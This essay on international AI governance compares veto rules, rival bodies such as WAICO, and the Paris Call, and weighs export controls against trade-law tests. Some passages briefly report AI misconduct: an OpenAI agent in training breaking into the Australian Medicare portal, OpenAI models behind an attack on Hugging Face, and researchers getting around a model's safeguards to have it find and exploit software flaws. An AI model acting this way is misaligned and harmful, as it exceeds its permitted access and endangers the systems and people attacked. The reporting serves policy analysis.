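The veto over Charter amendments protects the permanent five less than it seems to. Article 108 lets any of them block a change to the Charter, but it could not make African governments enforce sanctions on Libya. Similarly, a founder's veto could keep Malaysia or the Netherlands from changing AI licensing rules, but it could not make Malaysia inspect its data centres or the Netherlands withhold chipmaking machines.

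A fixed list of AI developers would also become outdated faster than the Council's. The five were plausible choices in 1945 as the main victors of the war, and it took decades for the absence of Germany, Japan and India to look wrong. Google's rise between July and November 2026 suggests that an AI list could look wrong within months.

To get both the United States and China to join, the founders of an AI licensing body might still have to offer each a veto, as the great powers demanded in San Francisco. The Security Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. A licensing body with the same veto rule could punish a secret AI programme in Iran, but it would need American consent to suspend OpenAI's licence and Chinese consent to suspend Moonshot's. To avoid this, the draft treaty denies the permanent five a veto like the one they received in 1945, but neither the American nor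 the Chinese government has shown any sign of accepting the treaty.

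## How excluded states build rival institutions and choose between them

States that cannot change an institution from inside can take an issue to a different one or found their own. Threatening to do so has won concessions when the institution's leaders needed those states and could satisfy them without giving up much. Otherwise, the usual result has been two sets of rules. By late 2026 governments had created several overlapping AI bodies and declarations. None imposes strict rules yet, so they compete mainly for members.

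### Reform, shift or replace

In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane describe how a dissatisfied coalition uses one international institution to challenge another. The coalition can press for reform inside the original institution. If that fails, it can move the issue to an existing body with a friendlier mandate or voting rules (regime shifting), or found a new body if no suitable one exists (competitive regime creation). Morse and Keohane call either move contested multilateralism only if the challenging institution's rules conflict with the original's or significantly change them.

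Forum shopping is more limited. The state picks the body most likely to decide a particular matter in its favour, without trying to change the rules. In 1996 the United States wanted to overturn Canadian measures that protected Canadian magazines. The North American trade agreement exempted Canada's cultural industries, so the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and won.

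A dispute over medicine patents shows how regime shifting works. The WTO's 1995 agreement on intellectual property required members to grant patents on medicines, after a delay for poorer countries. Developing countries could not rewrite it, so they took the issue of AIDS drug prices to the World Health Organization and UN human rights bodies. In November 2001 the WTO's members declared that governments could license cheap copies of patented medicines to protect public health. It also helped that activists had embarrassed the drug companies and that the American government had itself just threatened to override a patent during an anthrax scare.

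Powerful states also change forums. In December 2002, Spanish and American forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had no legal ground to keep the cargo. The next year, the United States set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal group that cooperates in searching suspect ships, rather than try to renegotiate the law of the sea. The founders of an AI licensing body could likewise work through an informal group if excluded states ever gained a majority in the body.

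### The founding of the renewable energy agency

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) is a useful precedent because it grew quickly alongside an established body. Oil-importing countries had founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, and it admitted only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Germany, Denmark and Spain belonged to the IEA but thought it favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. They led the campaign for IRENA, and 75 states signed its statute in Bonn in January 2009. The United States and Japan signed within the next six months.

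Johannes Urpelainen and Thijs Van de Graaf (2015), in *The International Renewable Energy Agency*, attribute the success of the agency (IRENA) to what it does for its members. It supplies data and advice, gives governments one place to go in a field divided among many organisations, and gets other organisations to promote renewable energy. Membership is cheap and demands very little. IRENA now has about 170 members. The International Energy Agency expanded its own work on renewables and agreed to cooperate with IRENA.

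The comparison with AI is imperfect in two ways. IRENA's founders were rich insiders who could pay for a new agency, but most of the states that licensing would exclude are neither rich nor insiders. Governments also gave up nothing by joining IRENA, whereas members of an AI safety body might have to admit inspectors or stop a company from training a model. IRENA is therefore good evidence that a new body can attract members by offering services, but it provides little evidence of whether such a body could enforce rules.

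### When the threat to leave wins concessions

Suppose membership of a licensing regime is worth 3 units to Malaysia. Joining a rival body would be worth 5, minus 1 in lost trade with the founders, so Malaysia gains by leaving unless the founders raise the value of staying to 4. Suppose that concession would leave the founders 1 unit worse off. They should make it if losing Malaysia's cooperation would leave them 2 units worse off, but let Malaysia leave if the loss would be only 0.5.

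| | Founders lose little if the state leaves | Founders lose a lot if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| State would do worse outside | It stays and complains | It stays, perhaps after a small concession |
| State would do better outside | It leaves and the rules split | The founders concede, if the price is acceptable |

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy's comparison of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund fits this pattern. The two have nearly the same members and similar voting rules, but countries have more alternatives to the Bank because many other agencies lend for development. Voting power has followed changes in countries' economic weight more closely at the Bank than at the Fund.

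The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons belongs in the lower left of the table. Its supporters did not withhold anything important enough to persuade the nuclear-weapon states to disarm, so the world now has two nuclear treaties with different rules.

In AI, the Netherlands and South Korea could make a credible threat on their own through the chip supply chain. Kenya could not make one alone, but several dozen states in its position could offer their votes and markets to a rival.

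A successful threat to leave can also make a regime less safe. If South Korea demanded a vote on the rules or a place for its inspectors in return for staying, the founders could agree without weakening any safety requirement. But shortening the testing period for Korean models to keep South Korea in would give up some of the safety the regime was created to provide.

### The AI bodies of 2026

The main institutions and declarations differ in membership and purpose, but none can order a developer to stop training a model.

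| Body or text | Members or signatories | Purpose | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Yearly assessment of the evidence | Advice only |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members; first session July 2026 | Discussion among governments | None over states or companies |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 states on 16 July, 37 by 31 July, 38 by late November | Cooperation and wider access to AI | A council directs its secretariat; it cannot license developers |
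| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 states and the European Commission on 21 September | Testing, incident reports and perhaps a new institution | None; it makes requests |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 6 states and 10 companies on 9 November | Common evaluations and early warnings | Voluntary commitments |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 states on 15 November | Protection of AI supply chains | Working groups and members' own laws |

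The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. They are the most inclusive bodies in the table, but they have little to bargain with.

WAICO has grown fastest. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* counted ten African and 12 Asian states among the first signatories. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a Russian business report, puts the number of signatories at 38 and adds that Russia's formal acceptance took effect on 26 November. These figures count signatures, and a government may take months to ratify the agreement.

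WAICO looks a lot like IRENA. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's aims, and CEIAS, a European think tank on Asia, thinks the prospect of such access is what attracts members. The visible offer is still small. ECNS reports that China has pledged 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, or 1,000 a year for the whole developing world.

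China, however, is not an excluded state, and would probably host licensed developers under any regime that both great powers accepted. WAICO is therefore partly a way for one leading power to recruit states that the other might leave out. CEIAS expects WAICO to serve China more by giving it a standing group of supporters at the UN than by shaping the principles of AI governance. If the United States and China agreed to share frontier AI between them, China, WAICO's sponsor, would be helping to exclude its other members.

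The Call for Control comes closer to being the excluded states' own project. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published in September by the President of the Republic of Finland, lists 22 leaders, two of them Finnish. Canada was represented on that list, but the United States, China and the four other states within a year of the frontier were not. The leaders want mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. By 30 October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

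Some of the companies that would have to change their behaviour have signed the Paris Call. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the signatory states, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies. Global News also counts Japan as an endorser. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to set up ways to shut the models down. Signatories will also publish, in a common format, the test results that are safe to share. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

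The San Francisco Declaration is a technology security agreement under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The declaration's text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), leaves enforcement to each member's own policies. Asked about the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

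### States in more than one camp

On the lists above, 62 states had signed at least one of four documents: WAICO's agreement, the Call for Control, the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration. Eleven had signed two, and none had signed more. Roughly two-thirds of UN members had signed none, although later signatures to the Call for Control will have reduced that share a little.

| Signed both | States |
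|---|---|
| WAICO's agreement and the Call for Control | Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa |
| The Call for Control and the San Francisco Declaration | Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| The Call for Control and the Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| WAICO's agreement and the San Francisco Declaration | None |

(The names of WAICO's first 29 signatories come from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. It is an entertainment site and an odd place to find them, but its list matches Reuters' regional totals.)

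All eleven signed the Call for Control. It calls for safety measures without requiring signatories to choose a supplier, so Kenya and Australia could both sign it. The Chinese-led and American-led agreements have no signatory in common. That may be because each sponsor discourages overlap, or because the states that want Chinese help are not the ones that make chips for American companies.

Both sponsors are still recruiting. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week. That would make the Netherlands the first state with three signatures. China had also invited the Commission to join WAICO, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites a Brussels news site.

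The United Arab Emirates has joined several AI initiatives. In addition to San Francisco, The National lists a declaration on protecting children from untested models and a group of countries supporting the G7's AI principles. Their requirements are compatible, so the UAE gives up little by signing up to all of them.

Membership doesn't necessarily bring much benefit either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the next day the United States announced the chip rule that requires licences for shipments to Singapore.

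### How swing states profit from ambiguity

Some governments do better by refusing to commit fully to either side. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls them technological swing states. They have technology or connections that both great powers want, but they cannot impose rules on others.

A state can benefit from waiting when nobody knows whose technology or standards will win. Suppose that joining a bloc is worth 10 to a state if that bloc prevails and 2 if it doesn't, and that the two blocs are equally likely to win. Committing today is worth 6 on average. If the state waits and then joins the winner, it gets 10 minus whatever it loses through the delay, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 4. A great power can discourage waiting by putting a deadline on its best offer.

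Tran describes a different strategy in each of three countries, including South Korea and Singapore. South Korea delays choosing between blocs. It is an American ally, but more than half its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. After Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants. Singapore chooses partners issue by issue and offers audits and certificates that several blocs can accept, which are more valuable when nobody can verify a model by looking inside it.

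India tries to change what the negotiations are about, and as G20 host in 2023 it moved the AI discussion towards development and inclusion. It has also kept its distance from several camps. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that India belongs to Pax Silica but joined neither WAICO nor the Call for Control.

Tran's three cases show that these strategies exist but cannot establish how much influence they had, and Tran does not claim a full causal theory. The Korean case also shows that the gains are fragile, because by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might withdraw the waivers.

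The strategy depends on rivalry between the great powers. The Tribune argues that American and Chinese competition for markets gives India leverage, and a joint licensing regime would remove much of it. South Korea, Singapore and India would therefore have a reason to oppose the regime even if they did not want to train frontier models. A regime led by only one of the great powers would increase their leverage, because both sides would compete for their support.

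### What middle powers could do together

In an essay that PYMNTS summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept pre-release testing and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members as possible participants.

Suppose a required test costs a developer $200 million in fees and delay, and the developer earns $20 million in each country that demands the test. One country could not make the developer comply, because the developer would lose only $20 million by leaving. Fifteen countries that accept the same certificate could, because leaving them all would lose the developer $300 million. If each country required its own test at the same cost, the developer would have to spend $3 billion to stay, so it would leave. The coalition would also fail if six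 countries dropped out, perhaps in return for early access to a new model, because the developer would earn only $180 million in the other nine.

A common certificate could also protect people outside the coalition. Developers usually sell the same model in many countries, so a flaw that testers find for Brazil also affects users in Kenya. But a developer might withhold its best model from the coalition instead of having it tested, and the coalition's own hospitals and companies would lose access to it. The American government could also retaliate with tariffs or chip restrictions.

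Testing products before sale would miss risks that arise during development. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was still in training, so no country could have refused to buy it. To address such risks, countries would have to base market access on how a company behaves while developing models, and LaForge and Orr's audits would matter more for this than their tests.

Forming the coalition would be awkward because its likely members have backed different initiatives. India, Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration, while Brazil and South Africa signed WAICO's agreement. None of the four texts has all five countries as signatories. LaForge and Orr suggest preparing a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. They also want middle powers to share testing facilities and incident reports. This would be easier to start because it doesn't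 require anyone to threaten a supplier.

Excluded states could also build models together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (November 2025) promotes a plan for mid-sized economies to develop frontier AI jointly. The plan's backers, who include the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, warn that countries without their own models or computing hardware must choose between dependence and weakness. A credible joint project would improve these countries' bargaining position, because the licensed group would have to offer them something in return for stopping. It would also add a competitor, which increases the danger in most of the race models, so the project would be safer if it were used for bargaining than if it actually entered the race.

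### Refuge from strict rules or pressure to adopt them

A rival body weakens safety if developers can avoid strict rules by moving to its members' territory. For now there are few strict rules to avoid, and few places could host frontier training, because it needs a great many chips. Among WAICO's known signatories, only China is within a year of the frontier. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil could host large data centres, but the November rule gives Washington some control over the chips they can buy.

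WAICO and Pax Silica already differ on access. WAICO promises its members more AI technology, while Pax Silica promises to keep sensitive technology away from hostile states. They do not yet conflict over safety, because neither has set a testing standard or a limit on training that the other could undercut.

There is little evidence that the middle powers have influenced Washington or Beijing. The US Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color, but neither government signed. The two governments announced their own dialogue within days of the Call for Control, but their officials had already been discussing an incident channel. A commentary in The Jakarta Post complains that Southeast Asia has no representation in this channel.

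Companies have moved further. In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted outside evaluation and shutdown mechanisms, which the voluntary White House accord had only partly covered. BetaKit notes that Google and Meta did not sign and that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced. Companies that want customers in Canada and the Netherlands have some reason to keep those governments happy, so middle powers will probably get more from developers than from the two states where those developers are based.

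The IEA could respond to IRENA by hiring more renewable energy analysts. Competition from other bodies is less likely to persuade the United States and China to accept foreign inspectors in their frontier laboratories, because that would be a much bigger concession. The danger that a rival body becomes a refuge from strict rules would grow if the regime began without China, which could then use WAICO to supply chips and models to the states left out.

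## When a safety argument serves technological dominance

Governments are more likely to turn to a rival institution if they suspect that safety is an excuse for keeping them behind. China makes this accusation about American chip controls. Europeans made a similar one in June 2026, when Washington cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the Soviet Union made it in 1946 about the first plan to control atomic energy. Trade law offers a way to examine such accusations without first proving motive.

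### What the charge claims

The charge is that a government defends a restriction as protection against a danger but keeps it to protect its technological lead. If so, the government would keep the restriction even if the danger proved small, and drop it if the lead disappeared. Outsiders can rarely observe either situation.

A restriction can also serve both safety and dominance. Limiting chip sales to China might make a cyberattack less likely while helping American companies stay ahead, and different officials may support it for different reasons. Knowing whether a government is selfish or sincere is therefore not enough to judge whether its rule is useful or fair.

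Americans make the same charge against their own companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance suggested that when a large incumbent requests safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

### A test from trade law

Governments have long used health and conservation rules to keep out foreign goods. In October 1946, during the talks that led to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg complained that states often misused animal and plant health rules in this way. The drafters responded with an opening clause to what became Article XX, according to the WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*. The article allows trade restrictions for purposes such as protecting health or conserving natural resources. Under the opening clause, governments may not apply these restrictions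 for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as a disguised restriction on trade. A government relying on the article must show that its measure qualifies.

The best-known ruling on this clause concerned sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. The United States made its own trawlers use a device that lets turtles escape, and banned shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles in a similar way. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that the ban served a legitimate aim but ruled against the United States because of how it had applied the ban:

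- It gave countries in the Americas, mainly in the Caribbean, technical help and more time to adapt than it gave the four Asian countries, as *Understanding the WTO* explains.
- It negotiated a turtle treaty with its neighbours but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the countries that complained.
- It required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, according to Quimbee's *United States—Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products*, a summary of the later proceedings.
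- It turned away shrimp caught with the approved device if the country of origin had no certificate, which did nothing for turtles.
- It gave countries that it refused to certify no hearing, written reasons or appeal.

The United States kept the ban but changed how it worked. It began to accept other programmes that protected turtles equally well, and it admitted shrimp caught with the device in uncertified countries. It also offered training and opened talks with Asian governments. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate seriously before acting alone, but did not have to reach an agreement.

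Some critics thought the 1998 ruling gave away too much. SUNS (1998), a trade bulletin, warned that the United States could now enforce its own environmental rules abroad as long as it negotiated first. This is a fair objection, because even if those rules treated every country alike, Thailand could not have put similar pressure on the United States.

AI export controls would rarely face this test in court. Governments usually defend such controls under a separate national security exception, Article XXI, and the United States denies that trade judges can review its use of that exception. The reasoning behind Article XX is still useful for judging a restriction politically, and it suggests four questions:

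| Question | Basis in trade law | A warning sign in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind its authors? | Conservation measures must go with limits on domestic production or consumption | A government limits training abroad but not at home |
| Does it follow evidence of risk? | The restricting state has to justify its measure, which must not be a disguised trade barrier | The limits stay in place after tests find little danger |
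| Does it treat like states alike? | The ban on arbitrary discrimination | Two countries with equally secure data centres get different rights |
| Would a milder measure do? | Health measures must be "necessary" | A government bans what it could safely inspect |

A 1990 dispute over cigarettes shows how trade judges check whether a milder measure would have worked. Thailand banned imported cigarettes on health grounds while a state monopoly sold Thai ones. The panel hearing the case consulted the World Health Organization and accepted that reducing smoking was a good reason to restrict trade. But it found the ban unnecessary, because Thailand could have controlled ingredients and advertising for all brands.

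### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN, proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors. It would also inspect and license safer activities. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

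Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet government objected that the authority Baruch proposed would have a pro-American majority, interfere in the Soviet economy and leave the United States with the only bombs in the meantime. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

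The Baruch Plan responded to a danger that was beyond dispute after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It would eventually have required the United States to give up its bombs, which the later Non-Proliferation Treaty did not. But during the transition, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs through a series of stages with no fixed dates. If the agreement had then collapsed, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb.

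Under Gromyko's plan, nobody could have checked that the Soviet Union had stopped work on a bomb, so the plan was not a milder way to reach the same goal. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one, and he might have rejected any plan that ended it. The Soviet objection was therefore partly fair and partly self-serving, and each side used a safety argument to press the other to give up its advantage first.

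Excluded states would have the same reason to refuse a frontier AI treaty as the Soviet Union had if they were required to close their programmes in the first year while the licensed group promised to slow down later. Requiring both groups to act at the same time would answer part of the objection. For example, American and Korean laboratories could admit foreign inspectors on the same day.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

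In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy them almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. That is about half the number in Fithian's estimate for training GPT-6 Astra. The rule also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models outside the eighteen allies and partners.

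The administration said openly that it wanted both to keep chips and weights from its adversaries and to have the world's AI run on "American rails". Being open about these aims is not a complete defence. In a 1982 dispute over tuna, a GATT panel decided that an American import ban was not a disguised restriction because the United States had announced it as a trade measure, but Canada replied that an announcement was not enough.

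The framework did not limit how much compute American companies could use for training at home. It even required some of them to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, a rule whose benefit to the American lead was clearer than its benefit to safety.

The rule also treated similar countries differently. Ten European Union members were in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, were not, although all shared a single market and a common export control system. The worry about smuggling was real, but the caps were nearly uniform and barely reflected each country's record. India's basic allowance, for example, was the same as Malta's. Secure data centres and better tracking could have met some of the concern while restricting outsiders less. The rule made some use of these measures by letting approved companies exceed the caps and by allowing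 a country's cap to be doubled if its government matched American safeguards.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. It complained that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, but it did not claim that the danger had passed. That same week, Trump was in the Gulf promoting large sales of American chips. Selling chips widely can also serve dominance by making other countries depend on American technology, so lifting a restriction does not necessarily mean a government is less interested in staying ahead.

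### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, signed a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while only selected customers could use Mythos. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from other users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

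Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One was a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Press reports linked the order to an American company's warning that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards and could make it find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

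Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. The company had seen evidence of one narrow technique, which essentially meant asking Fable to read particular code and fix the flaws in it. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risk. He also said the order had not gone through a review by several departments and did not need one.

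On 26 June the US government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

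Allied leaders objected mainly to losing access themselves. In the Los Angeles Times' *Canada's Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026), Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada said that nobody had done anything wrong but that relying on one supplier was a mistake. President Emmanuel Macron of France called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the danger, but described the order as "strictly nationalist". In Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), he also promised more money for French AI and said that democracies wanted to keep advanced systems from authoritarian governments. He was asking for France to have access, which is a narrower demand than ending the restrictions.

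The European Commission's spokesman came close to the wording of Article XX when he said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* adds that European researchers disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted Europe to build its own models, while Paul Röttger of Oxford thought it could not compete at that level and should secure access through contracts, data-centre investments and trade threats.

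At a G7 lunch on 17 June, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, but it produced no binding result (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that leaders also discussed access for "trusted partners". Such an alliance could have answered the G7's complaint without addressing Kenya's or Brazil's.

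The order does poorly on most of the four questions. It did not restrict American users, who lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other customers, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos back. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government restricted one company's model and left a similar capability on sale. The order applied the same rule to a Canadian hospital and a Russian spy agency, although the government's legal argument concerned military intelligence in a few countries. The shrimp ruling faulted the United States for similar uniformity, because it had imposed a single programme without asking whether it suited conditions elsewhere. Within 18 days the government had settled for the milder measures of cooperation and reporting. The best defence is that an emergency order may have to be crude at first and that this one did not last long.

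This is a weak example of protecting a commercial lead, because the government disabled a leading American company's best product around the world. A feud may also explain the decision, since the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that June, at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. The evidence is consistent with officials having a real concern about cyberattacks and putting Americans first in their response.

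### China's complaint and China's conduct

Chinese critics see these episodes as part of a pattern. A Fudan University scholar argues in an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) that Washington fears losing its technological dominance more than any other AI risk, and prefers a small group that it can lead. He points out that the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive AI in Paris in 2025 and was one of two countries to vote against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026. ECNS notes that the British government also declined to sign in Paris. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China rejected exclusive blocs and the use of technology monopolies as weapons.

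Much of this criticism is fair. In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and boasted that the United States led the world in the technology. The November chip rule exempts companies based in the United States, so, like the 2025 framework, it doesn't restrict the country that wrote it. This suggests that other countries can't rely on Washington to restrict itself, though it doesn't show that the dangers are invented.

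China failed the same test with its export quotas on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It defended the quotas as conservation, but the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO. The WTO ruled against China in 2014, largely because China had not imposed comparable limits on its own industries. China then removed the quotas, much as the United States had corrected its shrimp ban.

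There is reason to doubt that China's newer controls on rare earths follow evidence of risk. China justified the October 2025 rules on security grounds, then suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce, although the military uses of the metals had not changed. The Daily Jagran (2026) describes China's use of critical minerals and rare-earth processing as an attempt to gain an edge, in contrast with American restrictions on chips.

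China's record on sharing AI models is better. Its companies release open-weight models, and Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. But openness also suits a country that is behind, because it wins users and makes the leading companies' paid products less attractive. We won't know whether China would stay this open with a lead until it has one. Its sponsorship of the new Shanghai organisation is weak evidence that it would, since membership does not oblige China to share its best models.

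### Dangers that are real and profitable

Supporters of restriction can reply that a danger can be real even if somebody profits from preventing it. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from fear of fire, for example, but houses do catch fire. Still, outsiders should treat a restriction as weaker evidence of danger when those who impose it profit from it.

Suppose a South Korean official thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or exaggerated. A government with nothing to gain from a restriction might impose it in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 10% where it is exaggerated. Seeing that government impose it should raise the official's belief that the danger is real from 50% to 89%. A government that benefits from the restriction might impose it in 90% of the real cases and 70% of the exaggerated ones, so its decision should raise the official's belief to only 56%. The second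 government's restriction is weak evidence that the danger is real, but it gives the official no reason to think the danger is exaggerated.

Excluded states therefore need evidence from people who do not gain from the restriction. The attack on Hugging Face is fairly good evidence, because the victim detected and reported it before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their concern is more credible because a slowdown could cost them money. But they are not entirely disinterested, since it might also preserve their companies' lead.

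When the evidence of danger is good, excluded states can get the restriction applied more fairly without ending it, as the Asian shrimp exporters did in practice. They could ask that licensed companies obey a speed limit at home, that the licensing body give written reasons for refusing an applicant, and that a Korean laboratory be able to qualify if it is as secure as an American one. None of these changes would weaken a safety requirement. A fixed list of licensed countries could not meet the last request, and its defenders would have to show why the number of host countries matters for safety when the laboratories are equally secure.

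## What compensation buys and when exclusion is worth its cost

If the licensed group refuses a licence to a secure South Korean laboratory, it can still compensate South Korea for staying out. Compensation could make outsiders less likely to train frontier models in secret. On the assumptions used below, the likelihood of secret training largely determines whether restriction is safer than leaving everyone free to train these models. The difficulty is that outsiders give up their programmes at the start and receive most of the compensation later, when the licensed group may be further ahead and need them less.

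### What the licensed group could offer

A licensing regime can bar a state from developing frontier models, deny it a say in the rules or leave its people without access to the models. No single offer repairs all of this:

| Offer | What it repairs | Whether outsiders could enforce it after the lead has grown |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the models | Lack of access | Hardly, if the models run abroad; better if chips and weights are already in the country |
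| A share of revenue | None of the three, though it pays for lost business | Hardly, unless outsiders already hold the money or shares |
| Security guarantees | None of the three, though they reduce the fear behind some secret programmes | Not against the guarantor itself |
| Votes on the rules | Lack of a say | Only where the licensed group cannot act without the vote |
| An expiry date | The ban on development, eventually | Partly, if the ban lapses automatically and outsiders still have engineers and chips |

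Access is the easiest form of compensation to offer, because developers already want customers. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States support other countries' access to AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing. This might work for a government that mainly wants better hospitals, but not for one that wants an AI industry.

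Access can also be worth less where people can't afford to use a model or lack reliable internet. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. An offer to Ethiopia would therefore need to include subsidies and internet cables as well as permission to buy.

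Suppliers can also withdraw access quickly. In February 2026, *Reducing global imbalances in AI*, a paper from T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7, called access "fragile and reversible" and proposed binding access rights and continuity clauses. Four months later, the US government's order against Anthropic cut off even close allies. A continuity clause might have given those allies grounds for a legal complaint, but it would not have restored their access.

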